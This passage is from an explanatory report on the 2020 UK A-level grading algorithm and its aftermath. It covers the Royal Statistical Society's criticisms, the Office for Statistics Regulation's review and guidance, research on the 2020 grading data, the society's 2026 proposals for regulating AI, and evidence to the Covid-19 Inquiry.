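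After questioning Ofqual and the department about the summer's results, the committee concluded that Ofqual should have published the model and its alternatives for outside experts to examine, Tes reported. The society had taken a similar position in August.

### Whether the society spoke with hindsight

The society said in August that its criticisms were not hindsight, and the dates mostly support this. In its June evidence, it said it had raised its concern about uncertainty over middle-ranked students in its letter of 9 April. In the same evidence, nine weeks before the A-level results, it warned about volatile centres and called for greater openness.

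The claim is weaker on the optimism of teachers' grades. In June the society asked whether particular groups of students tended to do better or worse than predicted, but it did not say that teachers' grades would be too high overall. It said so plainly on 6 August, almost four months after Ofqual had made the same point in its consultation. The August statement was also the first of the society's three documents to propose collecting coursework and mock results, but centres had submitted their data long before.

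The society wrote on 6 August that it could understand why some statistical adjustment was necessary, and it did not ask Ofqual to let teachers' grades stand. On 14 August it wrote that unadjusted grades might be unfair to students in other years and to the universities and employers who relied on them.

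## The independent review and the society's later calls for scrutiny

On 12 August, two days before the society asked it for a review, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR, 2020) publicly backed Ofqual on one of the main points in dispute. It said it had supported the UK exam regulators' decisions not to publish their models before the results. The OSR feared that early publication might influence the grades centres submitted, or that several organisations would try to recreate the models and publish conflicting estimates. It wanted the regulators to publish their methods with the results, as Scotland's regulator had just done. It also said that regulating the operational use of models was outside its role, and that it would not typically review what a model meant for individual results.

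### The request and the terms of the review

The society framed its request to fit those limits. In *Professor Deborah Ashby OBE and Sharon Witherspoon MBE, RSS to Ed Humpherson*, a letter dated 14 August, the society's president, Deborah Ashby, and Witherspoon asked the OSR to judge whether the models in all four UK nations, and the process behind them, had achieved the quality and trustworthiness that the code of practice for statistics requires (Ashby and Witherspoon, 2020). They said they were not asking it to look at individual grades. They argued that a review would be worth having even if the government never cancelled exams again, because the same questions about openness would arise wherever public bodies used algorithms.

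Ed Humpherson, the OSR's director general for regulation, agreed on 18 August, the day after Ofqual abandoned the model. In *Ed Humpherson to RSS* (2020), he promised to consider how far the organisations that developed the models had complied with the code's principles. He ruled out taking a view on individual results or on the best way to award grades without exams. The second exclusion made the OSR unlikely to say whether the society's idea of using more of each student's record would have worked better.

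The code has three pillars. Trustworthiness concerns the people and organisations that produce statistics, especially how open they are. Quality concerns the data, the methods and the checks on both. Value concerns whether the result serves the public good. An accurate model could therefore still fall short, for instance if its developers had not told the public about its limitations. The OSR used the code's principles to decide what evidence to gather and how to weigh it, although the code does not explicitly govern algorithms.

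In the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models*, Humpherson asked Taylor at Ofqual how far the way the regulators developed and communicated their models had supported public confidence, and how far the algorithms suited their purpose.

Humpherson first aimed to publish the review in September 2020, then at the end of October. According to the timeline in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020), the date then moved to November and later to the New Year, partly to give the exam regulators time to comment. The report came out on 2 March 2021. By then the government had decided that teachers would set that summer's grades, without an algorithm.

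Four people provided technical oversight: Sir Ian Diamond, the National Statistician; Sir David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority; and the statisticians David Hand and Sir David Spiegelhalter. None of them helped run Ofqual, but some had links to other interested bodies. Spiegelhalter co-chaired the Covid-19 task force of the Royal Statistical Society, which had asked for the review. One of the review's recommendations was that public bodies should consult Diamond.

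The review's aim also became milder. In August Humpherson had written of compliance with the code. In October Emily Carless, who led the review, said the OSR was not looking backwards or trying to apportion blame. In the final report, the OSR said it did not mean to pass definitive judgement on whether any regulator had performed well or badly, although the society had asked for something closer to such a judgement.

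### What the OSR found

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) met the four regulators, studied public documents and published its conclusions in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). All four nations had combined teachers' judgements with past results in some way, and all later reissued grades based on what schools and colleges had submitted. The OSR thought any model would have struggled to win public confidence in the circumstances. The regulators had no earlier version to learn from, little data for testing and very little time. The OSR also found that everyone involved had acted with honesty and integrity.

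The OSR's findings supported the society most on the need for outside challenge. The OSR acknowledged that the regulators had consulted experts in education and qualifications and done extensive analysis. But it found "limited professional statistical consensus" on the method, and said the regulators had not exposed their methods to the widest possible audience of experts. It said that a greater range of technical challenge might have produced more agreement. However, the OSR accepted that time was a constraint, and it did not claim that more statisticians would have produced fairer grades.

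It also agreed with the society about uncertainty. In its view, the regulators had placed great confidence in models' ability to predict a single grade for every student in every course while holding national standards steady, and had not fully communicated how uncertain the results were. It might have helped to discuss these limits, and how appeals would deal with them, more in public.

The OSR was more lenient about the failure to publish the full method in advance. It listed the regulators' reasons, including short timescales, a wish not to make students anxious and concern about the effect on schools' grades. The OSR had endorsed the decision in August 2020, so it was partly reviewing its own position. The executive summary contains no finding that the regulators should have published the full method sooner, although the OSR advised future developers to be open about a model and its limitations.

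The OSR also did not rule on the society's statistical criticisms. It named two problems the society had raised as difficulties for the regulators: the normal variability of exam results, and the gap between some schools' proposed grades and their past results. But it did not say how well Ofqual's model had dealt with them.

One of the OSR's firmer criticisms concerned checks on individual results, which the society's letter had not mentioned. The regulators had analysed the results mainly in aggregate, with limited human review of individual cases before results day, and had expected appeals to catch the problems. The OSR thought the outcry over students whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions was foreseeable, and said developers should examine such cases before release. In *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, Ofqual researchers later tried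 to identify the students for whom the model would have been unreliable.

The OSR also considered the widespread belief that the models had disadvantaged poorer students. The regulators' analyses showed that attainment gaps between groups had not widened. But the models relied on past results that already contained those gaps, and the regulators had said little about this publicly beforehand. The OSR considered perceived unfairness a key cause of public dissatisfaction.

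The executive summary mentions neither the RSS nor the non-disclosure agreement. The OSR said that lack of time had limited outside challenge, whereas the society blamed the agreement's terms for the absence of its two Fellows. The review therefore did not settle the argument between the society and Taylor.

### Recommendations to government

The OSR addressed its five recommendations to the centre of government, not to Ofqual. It wanted the heads of the government's analysis and digital functions to lead jointly on models. Those functions were to work with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to compile a directory of guidance and write advice on testing whether the public would accept a model. The OSR also wanted a clear division of responsibility between whoever commissions a model, typically a minister, and the officials who build it. In 2020 that would have meant separating Williamson's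 request for a familiar grade distribution from Ofqual's decisions about how to achieve it.

The fifth recommendation was that any government body developing an advanced model of high public value should consult the National Statistician, who could draw on experts at the Office for National Statistics. The society had made a similar suggestion in 2020, when it named that office as a possible reviewer of Ofqual's method.

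The OSR did not want public bodies to give up on models. It quoted Williamson's promise in January 2021 to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms" and worried that fear of another backlash would discourage useful statistical work.

### The society's response and the 2021 grades

The Royal Statistical Society claimed vindication on the day the OSR published its review. In *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* (2021), it said the OSR had confirmed that the regulators could have considered other approaches and that outside experts might have helped them do so. The OSR's finding on technical challenge supports the point about outside experts, but the OSR gave weaker support to the point about other approaches, since it said only that different choices in some areas might have led to a different outcome.

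The society also described an alternative that it had not raised in its letter of 14 August. Instead of adjusting grades by formula, exam boards could have used statistics to identify schools whose grades looked doubtful and asked them for evidence. In the invented class of 20, the board would have asked the school why its teachers proposed six As when past results implied two. If the school had answered convincingly, the third-ranked student could have kept the A.

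The society accepted that this would have allowed more grade inflation, and that time pressure was a real obstacle. It noted that Cambridge Assessment had raised the same idea, which the society thought could have been legal and fair. But generous grading was so common that the boards would have had to either query a great many classes in a few weeks or let all but the most generous grades stand.

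By March 2021 the society was worried that grading would involve too little statistical checking. The government's plan for that summer relied on teachers and mentioned statistical checks only vaguely. The society asked the exam regulators and boards to explain, before the results came out, how they would use schools' past results to check the grades. Witherspoon said that Williamson risked missing the point by pledging to use no algorithms, because the problem in 2020 had been an algorithm unfit for its purpose.

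The exam boards used statistical evidence to choose schools for further investigation. In its *RSS statement on 2021 A level results*, issued on 10 August 2021, the Royal Statistical Society asked for a full and transparent account of that evidence. Ofqual had published some information and promised more later in the year. The society was concerned about consistency between schools because attainment gaps had widened for Black candidates, students on free school meals and those from very deprived areas. Some of the change probably reflected lost learning, but without consistent assessment nobody could tell how much. The society also welcomed Ofqual's analyses of the results as detailed and helpful.

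### Research on the 2020 data

Ofqual acted on Taylor's idea of opening the grading data to researchers, and by December 2020 it had appointed an advisory board with members from the Office for National Statistics, two universities and several education research organisations. Its chair, Julius Weinberg, wrote in an Ofqual blog post (2020) that trust in the grading system had clearly suffered and that independent researchers should be able to hold the system to account. He reported that at the first meeting the outside members raised issues Ofqual's staff had not thought of and helped them reorder some priorities. The society had argued in April that outsiders could help in the same way with the grading model.

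The data became available in August 2021. Ofqual announced in *2020 GRADE data-sharing agreement reached* (2021) that accredited researchers could apply to use a dataset called GRADE through the secure service Taylor had suggested. It contained the teachers' grades and the calculated grades for 2020, along with exam results from 2017 onwards, and researchers could link these to pupil records and university applications. In *Ed Humpherson to Dr Jo Saxton (Ofqual)*, Humpherson congratulated the regulator on its commitment to transparency. The qualifications data now run to 2024, according to ADR UK's *GRading and Admissions Data England-Ofqual-DfE* (2026).

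Ofqual, Ofsted and the Department for Education explored the data first. In *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) added up the differences between calculated grades and teachers' grades across each candidate's subjects. They found that 10.3% of candidates had calculated grades at least three grades lower in total. A student who dropped one grade in each of three A levels would be in that group. Counting each entry separately hides such cases, although a university deciding on an offer would see all three results together.

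Stratton, Zanini and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, studied the teachers' grades that replaced the model's. Average grades rose most, compared with earlier years, at schools and colleges with weaker past results. The researchers thought this was probably because students already at the top of the scale had little room to rise. Cassagneau-Francis (2024), in *Exploring gaps in teacher judgements and the implications for university admissions*, noted that Ofqual's analysis also found limited evidence that students' characteristics influenced teachers' grades. His project compares students whom teachers ranked close together but placed on opposite sides of a grade boundary, to see whether they went on to different universities.

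Independent researchers at the University of Bristol also received £299,000 for *The 2020 GCSE and A-level 'exam grades fiasco'*, a two-year project on students' grades and Ofqual's algorithm that began in October 2021. Ofqual's *Publications based on the GRADE dataset* (2024) lists eight works, mostly about teachers' judgements, differences between groups of students and university admissions. But none of the titles refers to a comparison between Ofqual's model and an alternative, which would be the most direct test of the society's statistical criticisms.

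### Guidance on models and the society's proposals for AI

After its report, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2022) published guidance that applied the code's three pillars to models that inform public decisions, from simple regressions to machine learning, and included a checklist for developers. In *Planning a model that serves the public good*, the OSR advised developers to consider, before they build or change a model, whether the approach is right for its intended use and what effects it might have later. The directory that the OSR had recommended took longer. In *Relevant organisations for technical guidance*, the OSR said the directory would help in future, and meanwhile listed organisations that public bodies could turn to.

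The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) now expects openness about much more than models. Its guidance (OSR, 2025) makes "intelligent transparency" the default for public bodies, so they should be open, clear and accessible about the data and analysis they use in public without waiting to be asked. The OSR still relies on persuasion. Its *Public confidence and use of statistics* reported that the code had become clearer about involving the public in official statistics, but that practice was still developing.

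The Royal Statistical Society published two papers on artificial intelligence in 2026. In *AI is Statistics*, it asked the government to include statistical thinking in its AI training, so that people learn to evaluate and question AI tools. In *AI regulation needs statistics*, published on 8 July, it went much further, arguing that many UK regulators lack the statistical skill to judge whether an AI system works. The UK has no single AI regulator and relies on existing ones to apply broad principles such as fairness and transparency. The society did not object to that arrangement.

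Schools were one of the society's three case studies. Teachers use AI to plan lessons and mark work, and the government is backing AI tutors. Neither Ofsted nor Ofqual has an explicit duty to assess whether these tools are reliable. An AI tutor has to infer what a student knows from limited evidence, and an early misjudgement could affect everything it teaches afterwards. The society wanted someone to test such tools before schools adopt them and during use, because their behaviour can change. It saw similar problems wherever the public sector uses AI in decisions that affect people's lives, including those on policing, parole and welfare.

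The society made five recommendations:

- The science and technology department or the AI Security Institute should find uses of AI that no regulator covers, and decide who should take them on.
- Regulators should expect organisations to evaluate AI systems in the settings where people use them. The government should also fund research on evaluation and produce a new "colour book", a practical manual in the same family as its Aqua Book on analysis.
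- Regulators should be able to require firms to produce new evidence about how their systems behave.
- Regulators should build up their own statistical expertise.
- They should also give organisations statistical guidance on evaluating AI, including on making the policy decisions that guide a system's behaviour open to audit.

The third recommendation would go further than anything the society sought in 2020, when it asked Ofqual to publish evidence that Ofqual largely already held, such as the options it had considered. Under the 2026 proposal, a regulator could order a company to run tests that the company had never carried out.

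### Evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry returned to the 2020 grades in its hearings on children and young people in September and October 2025. One witness was Sir Jon Coles, chief executive of the academy trust United Learning and a former senior official at the Department for Education. According to Tes' *Williamson admits ‘many mistakes’ made in DfE Covid response* (2025), Coles said he had warned Williamson that nobody could model the grades accurately and that trying to would be seriously unfair to hundreds of thousands of young people. He recalled Williamson replying that Coles might be right but that it was too late to do anything.

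This objection was more radical than that of the society, which accepted that some statistical adjustment was necessary. Coles also said advice from school leaders seemed to be "going into a black hole", as reported in Schools Week's *‘It’s too late to do anything’* (2025). On 10 July 2020, almost five weeks before the A-level results, he sent Williamson a letter on grading, which the Inquiry has published as *Letter from Jon Coles (United Learning)* (2025).

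Williamson told the Inquiry on 14 October that he did not remember making the remark. He blamed "groupthink" across the UK in favour of standardising grades instead of using teachers' predictions, and said he did not think people had understood how much unfairness the model would cause. But Williamson himself had instructed Ofqual to standardise the grades, and, according to Baird's 2020 article, Ofqual had told the government about the problems. If Coles's recollection is right, at least one outside expert also warned the education secretary before results day, without effect.

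The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) plans to publish its report on children and young people in the first half of 2027.
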